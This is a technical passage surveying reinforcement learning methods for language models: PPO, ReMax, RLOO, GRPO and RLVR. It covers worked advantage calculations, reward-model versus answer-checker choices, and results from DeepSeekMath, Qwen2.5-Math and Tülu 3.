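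In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested how much PPO gains from the critic's forecasts. They trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, with PPO's parameter λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose steadily as λ increased to 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline.

They attribute this to a pretrained and fine-tuned model having few likely tokens to choose from at each step. After the first token of a response, their model put about 60% of its probability on the single most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They conclude that the gradient is less noisy than in most reinforcement learning, so reducing the noise further isn't worth accepting a biased estimate. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch in their runs, and turning it off improved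 reward slightly. However, they took only two gradient steps per batch, which left the policy little room to move away from the one that had generated the responses.

### Baselines from extra samples

Without the critic's forecasts, PPO comes close to REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE does not rule out a critic: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which replaced human preference labels with a model's, used REINFORCE with a learned network as the baseline. ReMax and RLOO drop that network as well. They treat the whole response as a single action, a set-up that reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem:

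$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward, which can include the KL penalty for the whole response. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, $R(x,y) - b(x)$.

The baseline has to depend on the prompt because rewards vary widely between prompts. In a single minibatch, Li and colleagues saw scores from −14.25 to 7.25. A request for a short story and a question about the capital of New Zealand produce very different ranges of scores. If the baseline were one average over all prompts, the difference between a response's score and the baseline would mostly reflect which prompt it answered.

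ReMax uses the baseline that CodeRL had used with unit tests, the reward of the policy's greedy response $\bar y$:

$$b(x) = r_\phi(x, \bar y)$$

The greedy response doesn't depend on which response the trainer happened to sample, so this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's conversations and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with the SFT model's. ReMax won 81.4% of the comparisons and PPO 78.3%, a gap small enough to be chance. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 68.3%. ReMax and PPO differed more in memory use and training time. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, PPO ran only if the team moved the optimizer's data out of GPU memory, and one epoch took 2.9 hours. ReMax ran without that workaround and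 took 1.8 hours.

ReMax generates two responses where PPO generates one, but it trains one network instead of two. This is worthwhile when generation is faster than training, as it was for the paper's samples of 512 tokens. The advantage shrinks as responses get longer.

The greedy baseline can also make the gradient noisier. Suppose the policy gives a right answer, worth 1, with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer, worth 0, with probability 0.1, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of the right answer. The true gradient is 0.09. Without a baseline, single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03. ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy response, which is 1 here. Right answers then contribute nothing, each wrong answer contributes 0.9, and the standard deviation rises to 0.27. Using the average reward, 0.9, as the baseline gives 0.24, which is only slightly lower. Li and colleagues recognize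 this weakness and consider it acceptable in RLHF, where a policy that has nearly settled on one response risks overoptimization if training pushes it further, but this argument is weaker when the reward is an exact check.

Removing the critic did not prevent overoptimization. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a public 13-billion-parameter reward model. The Mistral model's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts from one dataset, but fell back to 92.80% with 40,000.

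RLOO samples $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

Leaving out response $i$ makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Unlike ReMax, RLOO trains on every response it generates. With $k = 2$, the update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

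Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the Canadian company Cohere, trained 7-billion-parameter models on the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues and on Anthropic's conversations. GPT-4 compared the results with reference responses from the two datasets:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
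| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| RAFT, best of 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The PPO runs make a doubtful comparison for RLOO, despite the large gap in results. On the Llama conversations, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 60, so PPO had probably settled on very short replies. Comparing the second and third rows is a better test of the critic. Neither method uses clipping or the critic's forecasts of later rewards, but one subtracts a learned baseline and the other subtracts the running average of all past rewards, which takes almost no computation. The running average did as well or slightly better in all three settings.

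RAFT fine-tunes the policy on the highest-reward response to each prompt and discards the rest. RLOO with two responses per prompt roughly matched RAFT with four. RLOO's performance also dropped less when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, since noise can change which response scores highest, and RAFT trains only on that response. They did not use human judges or study overoptimization.

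### From PPO to GRPO

Shao and colleagues built GRPO by changing PPO in two places, the advantage and the KL penalty. For each question $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

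Every token in the response gets this same number. The group average estimates what PPO's critic would predict before the first token. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a question half the time, the average has a standard error of 0.25 over 4 responses and 0.06 over 64. GRPO has no estimate for later tokens, so if a response contains a mistake and later corrects it, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction.

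In PPO, the KL penalty is part of each token's reward, so it passes through the advantage calculation. Shao and colleagues wanted to keep that calculation simple and subtracted the penalty directly from the objective. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for PPO's probability ratio at token $t$ of response $i$, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

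where $|y_i|$ is the length of the response and

$$d_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

InstructGPT's penalty used only $-\log u$, whose average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence. The average of $u$ over those tokens is 1, because the policy's probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the reference model's:

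$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[u] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = 1$$

Adding $u - 1$ therefore does not change the estimate's average. It also keeps the estimate from going negative, since $\log u$ is never greater than $u - 1$. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.4, then $u$ is 1.25 and $-\log u$ is −0.22, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. With the added term, the estimate $d$ is 0.03.

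The penalty's effect on the update is easiest to see in the gradient. With one update per batch, the coefficient on each token's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is

$$\hat A_i + \beta\,(u_{i,t} - 1)$$

If the policy has made a token more likely than the reference model does, $u$ is below 1 and the penalty pushes the token back down. It can never push harder than $-\beta$, which was −0.04 in this run, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. If the policy has nearly abandoned a token that the reference model favours, $u$ is large and so is the upward pull, though the policy will rarely sample such a token. (Averaged over samples, this gradient reduces the divergence of the reference model from the policy, which is not the same quantity as the divergence of the policy from the reference model.)

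The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Copy the current policy and freeze the copy as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of questions and sample a group of responses to each from the current policy.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Turn the scores into advantages within each group.
5. Update the policy on the objective above, once or several times, then return to step 2.
6. In the optional iterative version, retrain the reward model after a set number of steps on the policy's recent responses, mixed with 10% of older data. Then return to step 1.

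Shao and colleagues started with DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained extensively on mathematical web pages and fine-tuned with supervision on 776,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, they used about 144,000 English questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question, and set β to 0.04. One pass over the questions takes about 9.2 million rollouts, compared with 256,000 in InstructGPT's whole run.

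DeepSeekMath updated the policy only once on each batch. The ratio $\rho$ is 1 at the first update, so clipping never applied. The published objective includes PPO's ratio and clipping, but this run was in effect REINFORCE with a group baseline, rescaled advantages and a KL penalty.

| DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.2% | 36.2% | 71.7% |
| After SFT | 82.9% | 46.8% | 84.6% |
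| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% | 88.8% |

Scores on CMATH, a test of elementary-school mathematics in Chinese, improved even though reinforcement learning used only English questions. On all three tests, SFT added more than GRPO did, and GRPO did not raise pass@k. GRPO gained 5.3 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MATH, similar to the 6.2 and 4.4 points that Math-Shepherd had gained on a weaker model using PPO and a step-by-step reward. Shao and colleagues reported no PPO run on their own model, so their results show that mathematical training can work without a critic but not that it works better, a question that later runs reopened.

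### Eight responses to one question

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question and two are correct. Each correct response earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

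RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other seven. A correct response has one correct response among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. A wrong response has two, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

Including a response in its own baseline makes little difference. Subtracting the full group average gives +0.75 and −0.25, which are RLOO's values multiplied by 7/8, and for a fixed group size the learning rate can absorb a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation does matter, because the factor changes from one question to the next:

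| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | RLOO: correct | RLOO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

GRPO's advantages are 2.65 times as large as RLOO's when one of eight responses is correct, and 1.75 times as large when four are. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, which later papers count among its biases. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question under either method.

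GRPO also divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response. In the example with two correct responses, each token of a 100-token correct solution has a weight of 0.0173, and each token of a 400-token one has a weight of 0.0043. Researchers later traced a second bias to this step.

### The reward was still learned

The example uses rewards of 0 and 1, as people later did with GRPO, but DeepSeekMath used rewards from a neural network that Shao and colleagues had trained from their 7-billion-parameter base model. They used the answer key to label the network's training data, following Math-Shepherd's method, and then used the network to score the policy's outputs.

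A network gives partial credit and makes mistakes. Suppose it scores the two correct responses from the same group of eight at 0.9 and 0.7, and the six wrong ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. GRPO's advantages are then +1.78 and +1.10 for the correct responses, but also +0.76 for the wrong response that scored 0.6. Comparing responses within a group doesn't correct this error, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat that wrong solution.

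Shao and colleagues justified the group comparison by the "comparative nature" of reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. This training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so a score of 7 may be excellent for one question and poor for another. Subtracting the group's average score removes that difference between questions.

The argument fits a standard RLHF reward model better than it fits the reward model in DeepSeekMath. The zero point is not arbitrary for a network trained on right-or-wrong labels, or for a direct answer check, where 1 means correct on every question. In these cases, GRPO still benefits from a baseline because it reduces noise, but does not need one to make scores comparable across questions.

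Later summaries often blur the difference between removing the critic and removing the learned reward model. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) lists ReMax, RLOO and GRPO as methods with rule-based rewards, although all three teams used learned reward models in their main experiments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) introduces GRPO as a method that "does not require an estimated reward model", but PPO doesn't require one either. Both algorithms work with any numerical reward, and the choice of baseline is independent of where the reward comes from. Developers can combine a critic with an answer check, or group averages with a preference model. Work on RLHF still uses the second combination. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and has no critic.

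Shao and colleagues planned to improve reward models, and did not present GRPO as a step towards doing without them. Their plans for future work included reward models that generalize better and express uncertainty, and better process reward models. They worried about errors in the reward, since even PRM800K, OpenAI's carefully labeled set of solution steps, contained about 20% incorrect labels. To address this, they proposed an algorithm that tolerates noisy rewards.

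### Imitation against reinforcement

Shao and colleagues also compared GRPO with the methods that had dominated earlier work on checked answers, which filter responses for correctness and train the model to imitate those that pass. They described each method by where its responses come from, what scores them, and the coefficient it puts on each token's gradient. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, the coefficient is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

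They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekMath-Instruct in four ways and tracked its accuracy on two benchmarks:

| Method | Who writes the responses | What scores them | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The SFT model | Answer match | Ignored |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | Answer match | Ignored |
| GRPO, outcome supervision | The current policy | Reward model, once per response | Usually penalized |
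| GRPO, process supervision | The current policy | Reward model, once per step | Usually penalized |

Each method outperformed the one above it. The two forms of rejection sampling performed about equally early on, when the policy still produced responses similar to the SFT model's. The online form then performed clearly better. This is the cleanest comparison because only the source of the responses changed, and it is good evidence for sampling from the current policy.

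Process supervision in GRPO needs its own advantage formula. The trainer pools the scores of all steps in all responses to a question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and every later one. For example, take a group of two solutions with three steps each, one scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and the other 0.9 throughout:

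| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Solution A, advantages | −1.56 | −2.08 | −2.21 |
| Solution B, scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Solution B, advantages | +1.56 | +1.04 | +0.52 |

The bad third step in solution A counts against the two good steps before it, though most heavily against itself. In solution B, the last step gets a third as much credit as the first for the same score, because fewer steps follow it. The method assigns credit more finely than a single number per response would, but some of that credit depends only on a step's position.

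Shao and colleagues also tried two rounds of iterative GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, because a reward model trained on an old policy's responses may be unable to score the new policy's responses accurately. Accuracy improved markedly, mostly in the first round. Each round also resets the reference model to the current policy, so the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the SFT model. The gain could have come from the updated reward model, the looser limit or the additional training.

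DeepSeekMath presents GRPO's lead over online rejection sampling as evidence for penalizing wrong answers and grading responses by degree. But the two methods differed in their reward as well as their algorithm. Online rejection sampling used a check of whether the answer matched the reference, while GRPO used a reward model trained on the results of that check. None of the four runs used the check itself as GRPO's reward.

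## Replacing the reward model with a checker, 2024

In 2024, three teams that had answer keys or unit tests for their training problems differed in how much of the reward came from a neural network. In June, DeepSeek trained a reward model on test results and used its scores to reward the policy. In September, the Qwen team at Alibaba combined a reward model's scores with an answer check. In November, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used only the check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All three kept most of the rest of the pipeline.

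### A reward model trained on test results

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 236-billion-parameter model for programming and mathematics. For its reinforcement learning, the researchers collected about 40,000 prompts, with test cases for every programming problem. They trained a reward model on the test results and ran GRPO on its scores. They chose this over simply giving a program 1 for passing all its tests and 0 otherwise because some problems had only a few tests, which did not cover everything a correct program has to do, so the pass/fail reward might be noisy. They published no formula for the reward.

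If a wrong program has a 30% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, twenty tests will almost certainly catch it, but it will pass two tests 9% of the time and receive the full reward. A network trained on results from thousands of problems cannot distinguish wrong programs that passed by chance from similar programs that failed, so it tends to score them like the failures. This averages out random errors in the labels, but it doesn't help if the tests for every problem leave out the same case, such as an empty input, because the network then learns to ignore that case too.

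Zhu and colleagues compared the two rewards on in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems. The reward model clearly did better than the raw test results, and they used it in all later experiments. They show this comparison only as a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

A later experiment suggests that the result depends on the reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) introduces a reward model trained on preference pairs from verified programming problems and compares it with pass-or-fail test results as the reward for GRPO. On two synthetic datasets, the learned reward led by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 high-quality problems, it also did better than the tests, but two other reward models, one of them made for code, did worse than the tests. A learned reward can therefore be better than the tests that supplied its labels, but developers can't assume that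 a given one will be.

### An answer check and a reward model together

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept a reward model for a different reason in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. They wanted more detailed feedback on the intermediate reasoning steps, which checking the final answer doesn't provide.

They sampled six responses to each of 618,000 English and Chinese problems, labeled each response right or wrong by its final answer, and discarded problems on which all six responses had the same label. They then trained the reward model with InstructGPT's preference loss on every pair of a right and a wrong response to the same problem. Two right responses and four wrong ones, for example, give eight pairs. The answer key replaces the human labelers, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The labels don't measure the reasoning directly, so the reward model can learn which steps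 are good only from how often they accompany right answers.

For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues combined the reward model's score $r_m$ with the result of the answer check, $r_v$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the reward model's score to a value between 0 and 1, so a right answer gets a reward between 0 and 1 and a wrong one gets a reward between −1 and 0. Every right answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one, whatever the reward model's scores. The reward model only affects the ranking within each group.

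This guarantee covers the order of the rewards but not the direction of the updates, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. Here is an invented group of four responses, one of them right:

| Response | Answer | Score $r_m$ | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage with the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | −4.4 | +0.10 | +1.21 | +1.73 |
| B | Wrong | +4.4 | −0.10 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
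| C | Wrong | −4.4 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| D | Wrong | −4.4 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.58 |

Response B is wrong, but its reward is above the group average, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. With the check alone, the policy would become less likely to repeat it. The combined reward also produces updates when every response is right, whereas a check alone would give GRPO nothing to learn from. The reward model then determines all the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them large even when its scores barely differ.

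To limit how often such groups arise, Yang and colleagues sampled eight new responses to each problem and kept only the 66,000 problems with two to five right answers. They then ran GRPO with 32 responses per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001, one-fortieth of DeepSeekMath's.

They did not compare the combined reward with either of its parts, so their results don't show how much the reward model contributed. The reward model was still useful for choosing among the trained policy's answers. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on MATH with one answer, 88.6% with a majority vote over eight, and 89.8% when the reward model chose among the eight. In Math-Shepherd, by contrast, the scorer became worse than a majority vote after PPO, though that test used 256 answers. Perhaps the answer check kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, but without an ablation this is a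 guess.

### The objective of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of models that Ai2 trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released with all the training data and code. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, began with SFT and then used DPO on several hundred thousand preference pairs, which language models had largely generated and labeled. They added RLVR as a last stage. They describe it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model:

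$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They chose the value 10 in pilot experiments and did not tune it further. Only its ratio to $\beta$ affects which policy is best, so a reward of 10 with $\beta = 0.05$ has the same optimum as a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.005$.

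Although the objective looks the same, a reward with only two values has a different ideal policy. The exact solution is still the reference model reweighted by reward, but all correct responses now share the same reward, so their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another. At $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of a correct response against a wrong one rise by a factor of $e^{10/0.05} = e^{200}$, and wrong responses practically disappear. The ideal policy is then the reference model restricted to its correct responses. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, the divergence between the two is

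$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx -\log p$$

The policy must drift from the reference model by a KL divergence of at least 0.22 nats to always solve a problem that the reference model solves 80% of the time, and by at least 0.69 nats for one that it solves half the time. Once the policy always answers correctly, further drift doesn't increase the reward. With a learned reward model, some response can usually score a little higher, so further drift can keep increasing the reward. Training with a checker can still cause more drift than the minimum, because updates that make right answers more likely also change the model in other ways.

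Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts of three kinds:

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | The extracted answer matches the key |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | The extracted answer matches the key |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | The response satisfies the stated constraint |

### How the checker scores an answer

Take an invented problem in the style of GSM8K: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer key contains the number 27. Training on this problem works as follows:

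1. The trainer puts eight worked solutions before the question, the same ones that Lambert and colleagues use to test models on GSM8K. They encourage the policy to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. The policy samples a response, for example: "Six trays of 12 rolls make 72 rolls. After selling 45, the baker has 72 − 45 = 27 left. The answer is 27."
3. The checker extracts the last number in the response, 27, and ignores everything else.
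4. It compares this number with the key. They match, so the response earns 10. Any other number would earn 0.
5. If the policy reaches the length limit without ending its response, it incurs a penalty of −10.
6. PPO turns the reward into advantages. If the critic had predicted 7 at the start of the response, and we ignore the KL penalty and set λ to 1 for simplicity, the first token's advantage is +3. A wrong answer would have given −7, so PPO penalizes wrong answers even though their reward is 0.

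The rule in step 3 is crude. If the response had ended "so 27 are left of the original 72", the checker would have extracted 72 and given no reward. Faulty reasoning that happened to end in 27 would have earned the full reward of 10.

Answers to MATH problems are harder to extract because they can be fractions, expressions or intervals. Lambert and colleagues tried three rules: look for a standard closing phrase, look for the last answer in a box, and take the text between the last two dollar signs, which mark mathematical notation. Using all three rules instead of only the first sometimes raised the same model's score by up to 10 points. During training, a checker with only the first rule would have rewarded the policy for learning the closing phrase as well as for solving problems.

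Many later systems ask for a boxed answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, explains that a short text-matching rule can then find the answer however the model arrived at it. But models can carry the format over to tasks that don't call for it. On another benchmark that did not ask for mathematical notation, the trained Tülu models tended to use it for their reasoning and answers, which often interfered with the reasoning and made the extraction fail.

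The third kind of prompt has no answer key. Lambert and colleagues took ordinary instructions and added constraints from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions. They wrote a separate function to check each type of constraint. For "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", the function counts the paragraphs but does not measure their quality.

### Where the name came from

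Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", or RLGT. The prompts with constraints help explain the term "verifiable". A mathematics problem has one true answer to compare with, but countless responses can meet a requirement for exactly three paragraphs, and many programs can pass the same unit tests. "Verifiable" covers both cases because it requires only a program that can recognize a correct response.

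The Tülu 3 paper introduced the name RLVR, and the hosts of *The RLVR Revolution*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Lambert, credit it with first proposing RLVR. But rewarding a language model for correct answers was older. Lambert and colleagues cite STaR and several systems that learned from running code. Their closest predecessor was VinePPO, a PPO-based algorithm from earlier in 2024 that used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO and Tülu 3 both trained capable models directly on the answer check with a method that penalizes wrong answers, a combination that had been missing before 2024.

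Lambert and colleagues saw their contribution as making RLVR part of training a general assistant and extending it beyond mathematics. In a launch post also titled *Tülu 3*, Lambert stressed that the method raised average performance rather than improving one score at the expense of others. He also said the team planned to extend it to code and experiment with learned verifiers, so even at launch RLVR was not meant to permanently exclude neural networks from the reward.

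### How little changed in PPO

Lambert and colleagues also ran PPO against an ordinary reward model, to compare it with DPO as a way of learning from preferences. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO. They therefore used DPO for the preference stage and kept PPO for the checker. Their settings for the two kinds of reward were nearly the same:

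| PPO setting | Reward model | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Discount γ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for an unfinished response | −10 | −10 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Responses per batch | 224 | 224 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum response length in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Total rollouts | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Values of β tried | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

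The checker column gives the general settings for the 8-billion-parameter model. The final version of that model used β = 0.05. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with a lower learning rate and larger batches, and the paper gives its β as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another.

The checker runs made more use of each response than DeepSeekMath did, because they took four updates from each batch instead of one. The extra updates also allowed clipping to take effect. In the experiments on GSM8K alone, 100,000 rollouts meant about 13 passes through the training problems. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so the wider range of β does not mean that the checker needed a stronger penalty.

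Removing the reward model reduced the networks needed during reinforcement learning from four to three: the policy, the reference model and the critic. Lambert and colleagues still had to train a reward model to supply the critic's starting weights.

### What the ablations found

Lambert and colleagues started their experiments from an early DPO model and varied one part of the method at a time, using a range of β values on GSM8K.

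In the first comparison, the critic began as a copy of either the DPO model or a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general preferences. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher averages across all benchmarks. The critic's quality matters a great deal at λ = 0.95 because the checker's reward arrives at the last token, and its direct weight in an earlier token's advantage shrinks by 5% for every token in between. For a token 50 places before the end, the weight is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so most of the information about the result reaches that token's advantage through the critic's predictions. A preference model has already learned to rate text, which apparently makes it a better starting point for predicting correctness than a model that has only learned to write text.

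Ai2 also tried adding a general reward model's scores to the checker's reward. The checker alone did better on GSM8K, and adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the averages across all benchmarks. Ai2's reward model had learned general preferences between responses, whereas the DeepSeek and Qwen reward models had learned from test results and answer keys, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's and Alibaba's choices. Yang and colleagues also designed their formula so that a wrong answer could never score higher than a right one, which a plain sum doesn't guarantee if the reward model's scores vary widely. The experiment is good evidence against adding a general preference score on mathematics problems, but it doesn't test whether a reward model trained on correctness would help.

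Training from the SFT model reached the same reward on the training problems as training from the DPO model, but with a larger KL divergence from the starting point. This fits the formula $-\log p$, which is larger when the starting model is right less often. Despite the equal training rewards, starting from the DPO model usually gave better results on the test problems.

Overoptimization persisted without the reward model. As Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. The exception was the experiment with added reward-model scores, where the run with the largest divergence had the highest average. On GSM8K and MATH, moving further from the starting point did not reliably increase even the checker's reward.

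On GSM8K, the checker can mark every answer accurately while the model gets worse at tasks that the checker never scores. Gao and colleagues had measured a different problem, in which the proxy scored responses inaccurately. Some 8-billion-parameter runs scored higher than the final model on GSM8K (89.4%) or IFEval (84.8%), but they tended to do worse on other tests. The constraint prompts also led to the more familiar problem of responses that satisfied the constraint at the expense of the rest of the instruction. Lambert later wrote that models are robust to overoptimization on mathematics and code, which is why most developers do without a reward model there. That may be true of correctness on the trained tasks, but the Tülu 3 experiments give less reason for confidence about a model's other abilities.

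### The final models

For the released models, Lambert and colleagues started from their best DPO models. They trained the two smaller ones on all three kinds of prompts and the 405-billion-parameter one on MATH alone, because it already did well on GSM8K and the constraint prompts had not helped much in early runs. The table gives scores in percent before and after RLVR:

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
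|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.7 → 65.1 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

For the two smaller models, these gains are modest. DPO had raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 10.5 points, and RLVR added 1.7. The team also used MATH and IFEval scores to choose which checkpoint of that model to release, which probably makes the gains on those tests look slightly larger than they were.

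Benchmarks that the team had set aside during development are a fairer test. On DeepMind Mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 33.0% to 35.4%, so its gain in mathematics extended beyond the format of MATH. On a version of IFEval with new constraints, it improved only from 23.9% to 24.3%. It scored 82.4% on the original IFEval, and the gap suggests that it had mostly learned the particular constraints in its training data. Lambert and colleagues found similarly large gaps in other developers' models.

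The largest model gained the most, although its critic had only 8 billion parameters. Its MATH score rose by 7.4 points, but part of that gain only reversed the effect of DPO, which had lowered the score from the SFT model's 63.4% to 59.9%. The gain over the SFT model was 3.9 points. The first 25 training steps raised the score by more than 5 points. Lambert and colleagues had planned a longer run but ran out of computing time after 75 steps, when the score was still rising.

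## DeepSeek-R1 and the case against learned reward models, January 2025

On 12 September 2024, while these three teams were choosing rewards for mathematics and code, OpenAI announced much larger gains from reinforcement learning. It released an early version of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

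OpenAI said it trained o1 with a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and found that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not disclose the algorithm or the reward. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 learned to search within its chain of thought and doesn't run a separate search program, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how the model works.

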